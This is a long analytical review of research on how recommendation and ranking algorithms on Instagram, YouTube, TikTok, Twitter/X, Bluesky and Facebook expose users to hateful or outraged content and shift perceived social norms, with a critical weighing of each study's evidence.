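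The male profile began by searching for football. Its first video about "alpha males" came after 1 minute 25 seconds, 15 videos and five likes. The first openly misogynistic video was the 122nd, after 9 minutes 45 seconds. By then, the profile had also searched for video games and finance. By the seventh session, 47 of the 50 videos Instagram suggested presented rigid gender roles or discriminatory messages.

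The time an account takes to reach its first misogynistic video is weak evidence about ranking. If 1% of all videos were misogynistic and Instagram showed them in random order, an account would see the first one after about 100 videos on average. At the male profile's pace of roughly one video every five seconds, that would take about eight minutes. The profile saw its first misogynistic video at the 122nd, which is consistent with Instagram not steering it towards such videos at all.

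The later sessions are better evidence that Instagram responded to the likes. Semenzin describes an early slide, which the researchers regarded as borderline, that showed a woman as a distraction and told men to stay disciplined and focus on their goals. By the third round of interacting with content like this, they were receiving openly hostile videos. A boy who likes advice about discipline could plausibly be shown similar videos without choosing to watch an attack on women.

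The figure of 47 in 50 also includes videos about rigid gender roles, so it doesn't mean that 94% of the feed was misogynistic. Videos about such roles can be hard to separate from ordinary lifestyle content. For example, Semenzin says that Instagram steered women towards a stereotyped role with videos about cleaning, diets and Botox. Someone could object to all of these without seeing them as contempt for women. ActionAid campaigns for women's rights, and another organisation might have classified the videos differently.

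Press reports sometimes leave out the conditions of such a test. Sky TG24 states in the introduction to *Bastano 10 minuti sui social per visualizzare un contenuto misogino* (2026) that online platforms recommend at least one post belittling women to male users in Italy in under 10 minutes. The charity ActionAid tested only one platform, and the timing comes from one male profile that liked every sexist video it was shown. In its own summary, the charity says more cautiously that misogynistic content *can* reach people who never looked for it.

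### Antisemitic videos on Instagram

In *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), the Nexus Project, a research group on antisemitism, describes a similar test. A researcher opened a new account that followed only Instagram's official account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. The first was an AI-generated clip that appeared to show Jews worshipping the Antichrist. In less than an hour, almost the whole feed was antisemitic. The Christian Century's *Instagram is rife with antisemitic content, report says* reports that of 15 recommended videos, 14 were antisemitic and nine came from verified accounts.

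Meta, which owns Instagram, told Harrison Dupré (2026, *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*) that the report contained factual inaccuracies. It also said that it had removed no protections specific to antisemitism, and that the prevalence of hateful conduct violations on its platforms had stayed consistent since 2025.

Harrison Dupré then repeated the test for the technology site Futurism and described it in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (2026). The reporter searched for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism". At first, the results mixed hateful posts with harmless ones, such as a travel video about beautiful synagogues. Harrison Dupré tapped on some of the hateful posts and looked through accounts that shared them, but did not like any posts or follow any accounts. Antisemitic conspiracy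 theories reached the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. When Harrison Dupré repeated the original searches, almost all the results were bigoted or conspiratorial. Instagram also began to recommend racial pseudoscience, attacks on Muslims and misogyny.

Meta replied that creating a new account to engage with certain content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". The objection is partly fair. Most users have years of history on Instagram, which would dilute the effect of a few searches, and few people curious about Judaism go on to browse several antisemitic accounts. But some real users have new accounts, and a teenager doing homework on Judaism might well search for "synagogue" and tap something shocking.

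Neither test can separate the effect of the searches from the effect of watching or tapping on hateful posts. A control account could make the same searches but open only the travel videos. If its feed also turned antisemitic, the searches alone would be enough to cause the change. Another control could search for "cathedral" and tap on the most shocking results, to check whether Instagram leads any new account that taps on provocative posts towards extremism.

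Meta's point about prevalence doesn't settle the matter either. A figure for a whole platform can stay the same while a small group of users sees far more hate than before. The figure also counts only posts that Meta considers violations, so it leaves out any that the Nexus Project considers antisemitic but Meta judges acceptable. When the Nexus Project reported videos to Instagram, Instagram quickly replied that they did not break its rules.

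The Nexus Project has difficulty showing why the feed looked as it did. It blames Meta's decision in January 2025 to stop most proactive removal of hateful posts and to stop demoting posts that its systems flag as possible rule violations. Ending demotion could raise the rank of such posts. But the project ran its test in October 2026 and has no earlier test of its own for comparison because, as The Christian Century notes, it had never investigated a platform before. Meta denies the connection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

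The Combat Antisemitism Movement described a slower route in a study released in June 2026. Users who engaged with ordinary self-improvement posts moved towards antisemitic conspiracy theories within days, according to *Instagram algorithm pushes users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog warns* (Benson, 2026). This fits the Nexus Project's finding that antisemitism circulates in men's fitness and dating content. Both organisations exist to oppose antisemitism, so they have expertise in recognising coded phrases but also a reason to publicise the worst results. The findings would be more persuasive if independent coders labelled the same videos without knowing which account received them.

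Both Futurism articles also describe suggested searches. Under some posts, Instagram suggested searching for "goyim brainwashing" ("goyim" means non-Jews) or "Jewish influence politics". These suggestions could affect perceived norms even if nobody taps on them, because users may think other people are searching for these terms.

### When YouTube leaves a language out

A ranking system can also marginalise a group by leaving out its content, even if it shows no insults. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues examined this possibility in *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic where both Kyrgyz and Russian are official languages. Some of the team had earlier spent about eight months with 15 Kyrgyz families in the capital, Bishkek. Parents there feared YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian. Of 74 videos the researchers saw children watching, 70 were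 in Russian and none were in Kyrgyz.

The audit used automated browsers on machines in Kyrgyzstan, each with Kyrgyz set as the preferred language. The researchers used each test account only once, so that one trial couldn't affect the next. Students fluent in Kyrgyz, Russian and English labelled the languages in all 10,741 videos by hand. Two students checked each video, and a third settled disagreements.

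The first experiment used 232 accounts in Bishkek and 232 in the village of Kochkor to record the first six recommendations on YouTube's homepage. Only 0.06% of people in Kochkor's region are native Russian speakers, compared with 23% in Bishkek. Yet Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common in Bishkek, and Russian ones were slightly more common in Kochkor, although that difference could be due to chance. YouTube did not appear to adjust its recommendations to the local language.

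The second experiment tested searches. The researchers took popular search terms from May 2023, sorted them into children's and adults' interests, and translated them to compare equal numbers in Russian and Kyrgyz. For children's terms, the odds that a result was in Russian were 51% higher than for adults' terms, and the odds that it was in Kyrgyz were 88% lower. Names spelled the same in both languages, such as "Гарри Поттер" (Harry Potter), brought up mostly Russian videos.

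The third experiment comes closest to answering the parents' question. Test accounts watched ten videos for children or for adults, in Kyrgyz or in Russian. They then took eight steps through the site, at each step either opening a recommended video at random or going back to the homepage.

| Videos the account had watched | Recommendations over the eight steps |
|---|---|
| Russian, for children | Mostly Russian throughout |
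| Kyrgyz, for adults | Mostly Kyrgyz throughout |
| Kyrgyz, for children | Kyrgyz the most common at first, but behind English and wordless videos by the end |

YouTube therefore recommended Kyrgyz children's videos less, even to an account that had watched nothing else. It can't have run out of them, because two channels alone offer over 1,300 hours, enough for an hour a day for almost four years.

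The random steps may explain part of the decline. A child who prefers Kyrgyz would probably keep choosing Kyrgyz videos, whereas the test account sometimes clicked on others, which gave YouTube evidence of different interests. But the random steps can't explain all of it, because accounts that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults took the same kind of steps and kept their Kyrgyz recommendations.

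Escher and colleagues conclude that YouTube amplifies Russian at the expense of Kyrgyz. The searches support this better than the browsing, because in the browsing it was English and wordless videos that overtook Kyrgyz ones by the last step. It is also unclear what amplification means here, because nobody knows what share of the suitable videos on YouTube is in each language. The researchers argue that if supply explained the result, English would dominate, because it is the most common language of uploads. This is a reasonable argument against a simple supply explanation, but YouTube could also be responding to what viewers in Kyrgyzstan usually watch.

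Whatever the cause, the recommendations could affect a descriptive norm. A child who rarely sees Kyrgyz online may conclude that people don't use it for cartoons, games or jokes. The people on screen may add to this impression, since only 2.7% of the 4,424 Russian-language videos in the audit showed anyone the Kyrgyz students perceived as ethnically Kyrgyz.

The study also tested a remedy. Some accounts first watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults, paused for five minutes and then watched ten for children, to simulate a parent handing a phone to a child. On these accounts, Kyrgyz remained more common than either English or Russian at all eight steps.

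When the researchers tried the same audit in Algeria, they expected French to displace local languages, but YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran. They decided they didn't know enough about local concerns to interpret the result. An outsider who had counted only French and Arabic videos might not have noticed this problem.

### Interests that fade on TikTok

Test accounts aren't always shown more extreme content over time. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in the United States for up to 16 days each. They gave most accounts an interest in one of four contested topics and a side to take, and used cooking as a neutral comparison.

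In one group of 32 accounts, each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that supported its side. After waiting a day, it scrolled through TikTok's recommendations for about an hour a day for 15 days. The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to decide, from each video's description and audio transcript, whether the account should engage with it. The accounts engaged with videos that supported their side and with any cooking videos, and skipped everything else after a second or two. On 350 videos that the researchers labelled by hand, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the side at least 90% of the time.

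| Topic (eight accounts each) | Videos on the topic over 15 days | Course of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Topic almost absent from the start |
| Vaccines | 126 | A few at first, then cooking took over |
| Flat earth | 735 | Grew at first, then cooking overtook it after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Stayed more common than cooking throughout |

Of the four topics, only politics kept a large share of the feed. If TikTok simply pushed people further into whatever divisive subject they started with, all four should have grown. The leading hashtags on vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses, so popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. TikTok may limit topics that attract misinformation, although an outside audit can't confirm this.

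In another group, accounts showed an interest in both cooking and a contested topic from the start. About 70% of their recommendations soon matched their interests, but almost all of those were about cooking. The researchers note that cooking is very popular on TikTok and that a less popular subject might not have crowded out the others. Still, the result casts doubt on audits whose accounts have a single interest or a narrow set. A boy who watches both fitness influencers and cooking videos may get a quite different feed from a test account that watches only fitness influencers.

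Pecher and colleagues did not test for misogyny or racism, so their results don't contradict the Danish study. TikTok could limit false claims about vaccines while still recommending videos that express contempt for women, particularly if it regards that contempt as lawful opinion.

### What users bring with them

Users' own choices may account for most of what they see, even when a platform recommends hateful posts. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) separated the influence of Twitter's recommendations from that of users' choices about whom to follow, around the American midterm elections of November 2022. They created 20 accounts that each started by following one Senate candidate and then followed more people every day. The accounts never liked or posted anything. Twice a day, the researchers recorded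 the first 50 tweets in both the ranked and the chronological feed. Twitter restricted two accounts, which left 18 for the analysis.

The researchers scored each tweet's author from −1 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). The ranked feed shifted the average score by about 0.12 to the right. Having a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one shifted it by 1.54, about 13 times as much.

However, a small average shift can hide a large change in rare content. Accounts with right-leaning networks were shown at least one tweet about a false or unsupported election rumour in 14% of sessions with the chronological feed and 28% with the ranked one. For left-leaning and neutral accounts, the study detected no effect. Ranking might similarly double some users' exposure to contempt for a minority while hardly changing the overall slant of their feeds.

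Twitter also influences whom users follow. Half of the accounts built their networks from Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions, so part of what the study counts as the network's influence came from another recommender system.

Researchers have had a similar disagreement about YouTube. Pecher and colleagues note that early audits found that following its recommendations led to more extreme videos, while recent work has found that they lead towards the mainstream. In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this with "counterfactual bots". Several bots first watched the same sequence of videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then kept watching the videos the person had watched, while the others followed only the recommendations, according to fixed rules. The difference between what the bots watched is an estimate of the effect of the person's own choices.

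On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people did, and the gap was largest for people who watched a lot of it. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, although the homepage changed more slowly. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that, at least since YouTube changed its system in 2019, what people watch has mostly reflected their own preferences.

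In 2023, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Veniamin Veselovsky and Robert West proposed an explanation for the conflicting results. In their simulation, people choose from a list of recommendations according to their tastes. A test account that clicks without regard to taste can end up among extreme videos because the system recommends them fairly often. Most people ignore these recommendations because the videos don't appeal to them, and the system then learns to recommend those videos less. Duskin and colleagues cite this work as a reason for caution about audits that ignore users' preferences.

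The YouTube study's reassuring result may not apply to TikTok or Instagram's short videos. On an ordinary YouTube page, users see a title and a picture and can decide not to watch, whereas a short-video feed starts playing the next clip before they can decide. Someone who swipes away from a sexist joke after three seconds has still seen it, and may have noticed that it has 200,000 likes. Also, the study measured partisan content rather than content that demeans women or minorities.

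### From possible exposure to typical exposure

A single test account can prove that a platform sometimes recommends antisemitic videos to a new user who has searched for "synagogue". Estimating how often this happens requires many accounts. If all n accounts in an audit see such content, and their results are independent, the lowest true rate that remains reasonably plausible (at the usual 95% level) is

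lowest plausible rate = 0.05^(1/n)

With one account, the rate could be as low as 5%. With eight accounts, as in the Danish study, it could be as low as 69%, and with 47, the number of trials for some of the Kyrgyz test accounts, it could be as low as 94%. Recording more videos from the same account doesn't help much, because each recommendation depends on what the account has already watched. The Nexus Project's 14 antisemitic videos out of 15 therefore count as one result. Accounts run on the same day aren't fully independent either, because a video that is popular that day may reach all of them.

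Even a thousand identical accounts would only measure what happens to people who behave like the script. To estimate exposure in a whole population, researchers also need to know how common each kind of behaviour is:

average exposure = sum of (share of users who behave in a certain way × exposure of those users)

Suppose that 2% of boys like every sexist video they see, and that 90 of every 100 videos in their feeds are sexist. The other 98% see an average of 0.5 sexist videos per 100. The average for all boys is then 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 0.5 ≈ 2.3 per 100, and the 2% account for almost four-fifths of the total. These numbers are invented, but they show how a test account that likes every sexist video could have an almost entirely sexist feed while most boys rarely see such videos.

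Researchers can get the 90 and the 0.5 from test accounts if they script both kinds of behaviour, but the 2% has to come from real people, through donated viewing histories like those in the Danish study or records that platforms hold. Using AI agents as test accounts could make the behaviour more varied and the audits cheaper to repeat, but researchers would still need those histories or records to know whether the agents behave like the people they imitate.

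## How a feed changes what people think is normal

Audits record what appears in a feed, but norms depend on what users conclude from it about other people. Simple arithmetic shows how wrong a user could be if she assumes the feed is representative of what people think.

### A feed as a biased sample

Suppose 5% of the posts on a platform demean some group, and the ranking system gives each of them three times the weight of any other post. Out of 100 posts, the five demeaning ones count as 15 and the rest still count as 95. Demeaning posts then fill 15 ÷ 110, or about 13.6%, of the feed. In general,

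share of the feed = w × p ÷ (w × p + 1 − p)

where p is the true share of such posts and w is their relative weight. A user who reads 22 posts will see about three demeaning ones instead of one. If she knew the weight, she could work backwards to the true 5%, but platforms don't tell users how heavily they have weighted what is on the screen.

Audits of X have found less amplification than a tripled weight. Morosini and colleagues measured a 39% increase in the share of toxic posts, which would raise a 5% share to about 7%.

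The error grows if the reader treats each post as a different person. If 1% of users write only demeaning posts, and post about five times as often as everyone else, they produce roughly 5% of all posts. With the tripled weight, their posts fill almost 14% of the feed. A reader who assumes that 14% of posts means 14% of people overestimates their number about fourteenfold. Ranking accounts for less than a threefold increase, and the users' frequent posting accounts for the rest.

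### How a few people can look like a majority

Who follows whom can also skew the sample, even in a chronological feed. If two people in a group of 20 post demeaning content, and each of the other 18 follows both of them and three ordinary accounts, the two make up 10% of the group but 40% of the accounts each follower sees. If everyone posts equally often and the ranking triples the weight of the demeaning posts, those posts fill (2 × 3) ÷ (2 × 3 + 3), or 67%, of the feed, which makes the two people look like two-thirds of the group.

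Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015) named this kind of error in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*. A person is under the majority illusion if most of her contacts have a trait that is rare in the whole network. The illusion arises from the friendship paradox, which is that people have, on average, fewer friends than their friends do. Someone with 100 friends appears on 100 people's lists, while someone with two appears on two, so the habits of popular people are over-represented in what others see.

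In one of the researchers' examples, three of 14 people have a trait, and each of the other 11 sees it in at least half of her contacts. When three different people in the same network have the trait instead, none of the others sees it in that many of her contacts. If people copy a behaviour once at least half of their contacts show it, the behaviour eventually spreads to everyone in the first arrangement but not in the second.

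Lerman and colleagues also simulated networks of 10,000 people and gave the trait to 5% of them. In the most unequal networks, where a few people had a huge number of connections, 60% to 80% of people could see the trait in most of the people they were connected to. The illusion was stronger when the trait belonged to well-connected people, and when those people were mostly linked to people with few connections. Among real networks, it was strongest among political blogs. If the best-connected 20% or so of blogs shared an opinion, it could look like the majority view to 60% to 70% of all bloggers. The illusion was weaker among users of the news-sharing site Digg who followed each other, and weaker still among physicists who had written papers together.

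The researchers assigned the trait in these tests, so the results show what can happen in a network but not what its members believed. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives another hypothetical example, using a friendship network from a karate club. If eight particular members of the 34 held an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 would see it in at least half of their friends.

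It is hard to tell whether a network is vulnerable to the majority illusion. *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026) describes a proof by Grandi and colleagues that it is NP-complete to decide whether any arrangement of opinions could put a given share of a network's members under the illusion. This means that no known method answers the question quickly for every large network. Checking one known arrangement is easy, because it only requires counting the opinions of each person's contacts, but a platform rarely knows what its users privately think.

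Ranking can also give an account the reach of a very popular friend by showing it to people who don't follow it. For example, ranking nearly doubled the number of participants who saw Elon Musk's account in the feeds that Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed.

### Learning from likes

People also learn what is acceptable from how others react to their own posts. Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a simple rule:

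new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × surprise

The surprise, or prediction error, is what happened minus what the person expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the person adds to their next estimate. Suppose a user expects 5 likes for a joke about migrants and gets 25. With a learning rate of 0.2, she will expect 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 likes next time. If the second joke also gets 25, her estimate rises to 9 + 0.2 × 16 = 12.2, which gives her more reason to make a third.

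The rule can also describe how people learn a descriptive norm by watching others. Suppose a user correctly believes that 5% of all posts are demeaning, but 13.6% of the posts in her feed are demeaning every day. With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate rises to 5.9% after one day and about 10.6% after ten. More reading brings her estimate closer to the feed's figure, because the rule does not correct for how the software chose the posts.

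*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of the rule on more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. In its model, people weigh the effort of posting against the likes they miss by waiting, and post sooner when likes have been coming in quickly. For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model explained the gaps between posts better than one in which likes made no difference. An experiment with 176 participants confirmed that the rate of likes affected how soon people posted.

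This is good evidence that likes influence how often people post, but it doesn't show that they influence what people post. Negative feedback may also not work as the rule predicts. Lindström and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users whose posts were rated badly went on to write worse ones.

### Likes and later outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court. The others, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger whom staff dragged off an overbooked United Airlines plane. The researchers trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation,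 together with blame or a wish to punish.

When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, for example from 5 to 10, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The estimate controls for how much the user tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received.

Brady and colleagues argue that such a small effect could add up over time or across a large network. That is possible, but they also found that feedback had less influence on people who had been tweeting for longer, so it would be wrong to compound 2% a day for a year. Getting more feedback than usual predicted more outrage in both groups of users, but getting less feedback predicted a change in only one group, perhaps because people notice likes more readily than their absence.

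Ranking affects this process by changing how many people see a post. Suppose 2% of viewers like a hostile joke. If the software shows it to 250 people, the author gets 5 likes, and if it shows it to 1,000, the author gets 20. The larger audience is no more approving, but the author may feel that it is.

Users whose networks were more ideologically extreme expressed more outrage, whatever their own ideology, and responded less to likes. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users had already learned the norm from their feeds. But outraged people may also choose to follow extreme accounts, so the researchers ran two experiments with 120 participants each.

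Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network. Half the participants saw a feed in which nine of the tweets expressed outrage, and the other half saw a feed in which none did. Participants then chose 30 times whether to "post" an outraged tweet or a neutral one, and saw how many likes their choice received. On their first choice, those who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen the neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet by less than two to one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes in both groups, and both groups gradually chose them more often.

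The first choice is the clearest evidence here that people can learn a norm from a feed, because participants made it before receiving any likes. However, the researchers had told them to work out what the network preferred and had given them an incentive to collect likes. People can evidently pick up a norm from a dozen tweets when they are trying to, but they may be less willing to follow it when posting under their own names.

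Outrage can also defend a marginalised group. The researchers' training data included tweets about the Trump administration's ban on transgender people in the military. All of these tweets came from liberal users, and more than half expressed outrage. The same learning could therefore encourage people either to condemn discrimination or to demand it.

### Reading too much anger into a post

Miller's account of pluralistic ignorance distinguished between having a bad sample of people and misreading the people in it. Social media can produce both errors at once. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how angry people really were when they tweeted. They used software to find people who had just tweeted about American politics, and contacted them within 15 minutes to ask how outraged and how happy they had felt. They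 later showed the tweets to 650 other people, who guessed how the tweeters had felt (Northwestern University, *People online might not be as outraged as you think*, 2023).

The observers overestimated the authors' outrage but judged their happiness more accurately. The overestimate was larger among observers who used social media more to learn about politics. Some authors may have played down their anger when a researcher asked about it, which would make the overestimate look larger than it was. The comparison with happiness doesn't rule this out, because people who want to seem calm would not necessarily misreport their happiness too.

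In further studies, the researchers built artificial feeds with either more outraged or more neutral political tweets. People who saw the outraged feed thought the platform's users were angrier in general, and based this mostly on a few especially furious tweets. They also rated new outraged tweets as more appropriate for the platform. The feed had therefore changed their idea of what others accept (an injunctive norm) as well as how others feel.

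Carriere (2026) reanalysed the data behind these results in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* and found that the original analysis had accidentally duplicated some observations in the first three studies. After correcting this, Carriere still obtained all the reported effects, including those on appropriateness and on dislike of political opponents. Because the reanalysis used the original data, it can't show whether new participants, or users of today's platforms, would respond in the same way.

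### When ranking produces the skew

In the artificial feeds, researchers chose the proportion of angry tweets. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four preregistered studies, with 7,295 participants in total, in which a ranking system skewed the feed instead. The researchers built a simulated social media site that ranked posts by active and passive engagement.

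The ranking amplified political posts that were moral, emotional or favourable to the reader's own side. Participants who saw the ranked feeds overestimated how common it was to post such things, which helped explain why they intended to post more of them. These are three steps in the argument about ranking and norms: more exposure, a changed descriptive norm and a greater willingness to join in.

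The evidence is weakest for the last step. The studies measured intentions, and people often don't do what they intend. The researchers also didn't randomise participants' beliefs about the norm, or anything that would change only those beliefs. They used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the feed's effect on intentions passes through those beliefs. But a feed full of angry posts might also make people angry, and that anger could be why they want to post, even if their view of the norm changed at the same time.

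The researchers also tried a bridging algorithm, a ranking rule that favours posts approved of by people who usually disagree. It reduced the amount of moral, emotional and partisan content, but participants then underestimated how common some of it was. The sampling formula shows why this could happen. If a ranking gives demeaning posts a third of the weight of other posts, demeaning posts that make up 5% of the platform fill only about 1.7% of the feed.

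Some people would welcome a feed that makes bigotry look rarer than it is, because users may then be less inclined to imitate it. But a woman who complains of constant abuse might find it harder to convince friends whose feeds show almost none, and a group with a real grievance might look less angry than it is. A platform may have to choose between showing people an accurate picture of each other and a more peaceful one.

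### The Bluesky experiment

Brady and ten colleagues took these questions to a real platform during the 2024 US presidential election. They used Bluesky, a site similar to X that lets outsiders build their own feeds, so they could control the ranking and knew exactly how it worked. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they recruited 2,000 active American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the election, each participant used one of three feeds, assigned at random:

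- an engagement-based feed, designed to resemble those of X and Meta, which favoured posts likely to draw reactions
- a chronological feed, used as the baseline
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly

The researchers surveyed participants every week and analysed about 20 million posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of posts on Bluesky as a whole were political and 6% were toxic. Almost 16% were moral, emotional or about the author's own group.

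The engagement-based feed showed more toxic political posts than the chronological feed, and more posts that were moral, emotional or about social groups. Moral outrage and political content increased the most. Northwestern IPR's *A Detox for Social Media* puts the rise in these two categories at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. However, Kellogg Insight gives a rise of 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% probably applies to outrage alone. If 25 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed were political, a 57.3% rise would bring that to about 39.

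The engagement-based feed also made participants think that people in their network disliked the other political side more, particularly after the election. This fits the concern about "false polarisation" that Brady describes in Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, where people may think the two sides are further apart than they are because software amplifies extreme views.

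Participants with the engagement-based feed also judged less accurately how acceptable others in their network found toxic posts. The university's accounts differ on the direction of the error. Northwestern University quotes Brady saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which would mean that they thought others were more tolerant than those people were. Kellogg Insight reports that they thought others were *less* tolerant.

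Kellogg Insight is probably right about the direction of the error. Northwestern University says the researchers did not expect that direction. Brady's earlier theory was that heated feeds make other people seem more accepting of extreme views, so only the opposite result would have been a surprise. Brady also told Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often start fights, and that people who see the fights conclude that their network disapproves. This explanation makes sense only if the feed made other people seem less accepting.

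If so, the feed made hostility look more widespread but less acceptable. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, a feed of outraged posts made outrage seem more appropriate. The results may differ because outrage is not the same as toxicity, and because people on a live platform can see others objecting. This suggests that replies may do a lot to protect an injunctive norm, even though they can also help an insult rank highly.

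Disapproval of rudeness may not be enough to sustain a norm of politeness, because people also have to believe that others follow it. A user who thinks her network hates the other side may stop being polite to them, even if she knows that rudeness is unpopular.

The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one, and its users judged the norm about toxic posts more accurately. After the election, they also enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. This result counts against, at least over a few weeks, the argument platforms often make that people would be bored without provocative posts.

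The two main accounts describe the diversified feed slightly differently. Kellogg Insight says the researchers made no rule about content and only reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement-based ranking usually over-promotes. Northwestern University lists a lower probability of toxic posts as part of the design. If the feed penalised toxic posts directly, the fall in toxicity is to be expected, whereas if it penalised only extreme accounts, the fall suggests that a small number of people were responsible for much of the toxicity.

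The engagement-based feed didn't significantly change how participants posted, liked or shared. The experiment therefore supports the claims that ranking changes what people see and that this exposure changes perceived norms, but it provides no evidence that perceived norms change what people post.

The study found no effect on behaviour, but it could easily have missed one as small as the 2% to 3% in the Twitter data, because hardly anyone in it engaged with toxic or moralised posts. Eight weeks may also be too short, since people may need to see a norm broken for months before they break it themselves. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the simulated studies, in which people only said they intended to post more.

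Bluesky's users also lean left, and Donald Trump won the election halfway through the experiment. Much of the extra outrage in the following weeks was probably about the result, and some of it may have been on behalf of groups that felt threatened by the new administration. The published summaries give no separate figures for posts demeaning women, migrants or ethnic minorities.

### Does hiding likes free people to approve of risky posts?

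If people hold back from endorsing contentious posts because others are watching, they should endorse more of them in private. X made this testable on 12 June 2024, when it began letting only a post's author see who had liked it. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) examined 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. The posts had received 324 million likes in total.

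Chuai and colleagues divided the accounts by how embarrassing it might be to be seen liking their posts. The risky group contained politicians, political influencers, performers on the adult site OnlyFans and people whom the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation, lists as extremists. The safe group contained actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. The researchers then compared the change in likes between the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. If likes rose by 5% for politicians and 4% for singers over the same weeks, hiding names would explain only about one percentage point of the rise for politicians.

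The estimated effect was a 1% rise, with a plausible range from a 2.3% fall to a 4.4% rise. The researchers also compared likes with reposts on the risky accounts, since X had not hidden who reposts, and found that likes fell by 1% on that comparison, which could also be chance. Chuai and colleagues interpret a further test as evidence that the true effect is practically zero. The ranges are too wide to support that conclusion, but they rule out a large surge of secret approval across the whole group.

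The 30 listed extremists are the accounts most likely to post marginalising content. Likes on their posts rose by 6.4% relative to the safe accounts, but did not rise detectably relative to reposts of the same posts, so the extremists may just have become more popular that summer.

Chuai and colleagues also asked 203 American X users to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to like posts on various topics in public and in private. Average ratings were 3 to 5 points higher in private for topics such as abortion, immigration and transgender rights, with no clear difference for art or hunger charities. But ratings for pop culture were also almost 4 points higher in private, even though few people risk their reputation by liking a post about a singer. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

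Several things could explain why this willingness didn't show up in real likes. Almost half of the participants learned about the change only from the survey, so many users may not have known that their likes were hidden. But the researchers still found no effect when they looked again four months after the change, which makes ignorance alone a less convincing explanation. People can also still see who liked their posts. In addition, a small number of very active or automated accounts give a large share of all likes, and embarrassment may not restrain them much.

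Hiding names could also affect a post's readers. Before the change, a user who saw a joke about her religion could check whether any of her colleagues had liked it. Now she sees only that 900 people did, and has to guess whether she knows any of them.

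## Experiments that switch or rewrite the ranking

In the Bluesky experiment, researchers built their own feeds. Other experiments have changed the ranking on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, either by switching users between ranked and chronological feeds or by rewriting the rule that orders the posts. These mostly measured political attitudes, especially affective polarisation (dislike of people who support the other political side). They provide little direct evidence about norms for treating marginalised groups, but they show how much changing a feed can affect people within weeks or months, and how much engagement the platform loses.

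### Turning ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting users from the usual ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more posts from moderate friends and fewer that were uncivil or contained slurs. This suggests that Facebook's ranking increased exposure to such language, although the category includes general rudeness as well as slurs against groups.

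Despite these changes, the chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation, disagreement about issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the ranked feed in this comparison was not Facebook's usual one. Around the start of November 2020, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break glass" measures to make untrustworthy election news less visible. According to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, these measures cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, and Meta reversed them in March 2021.

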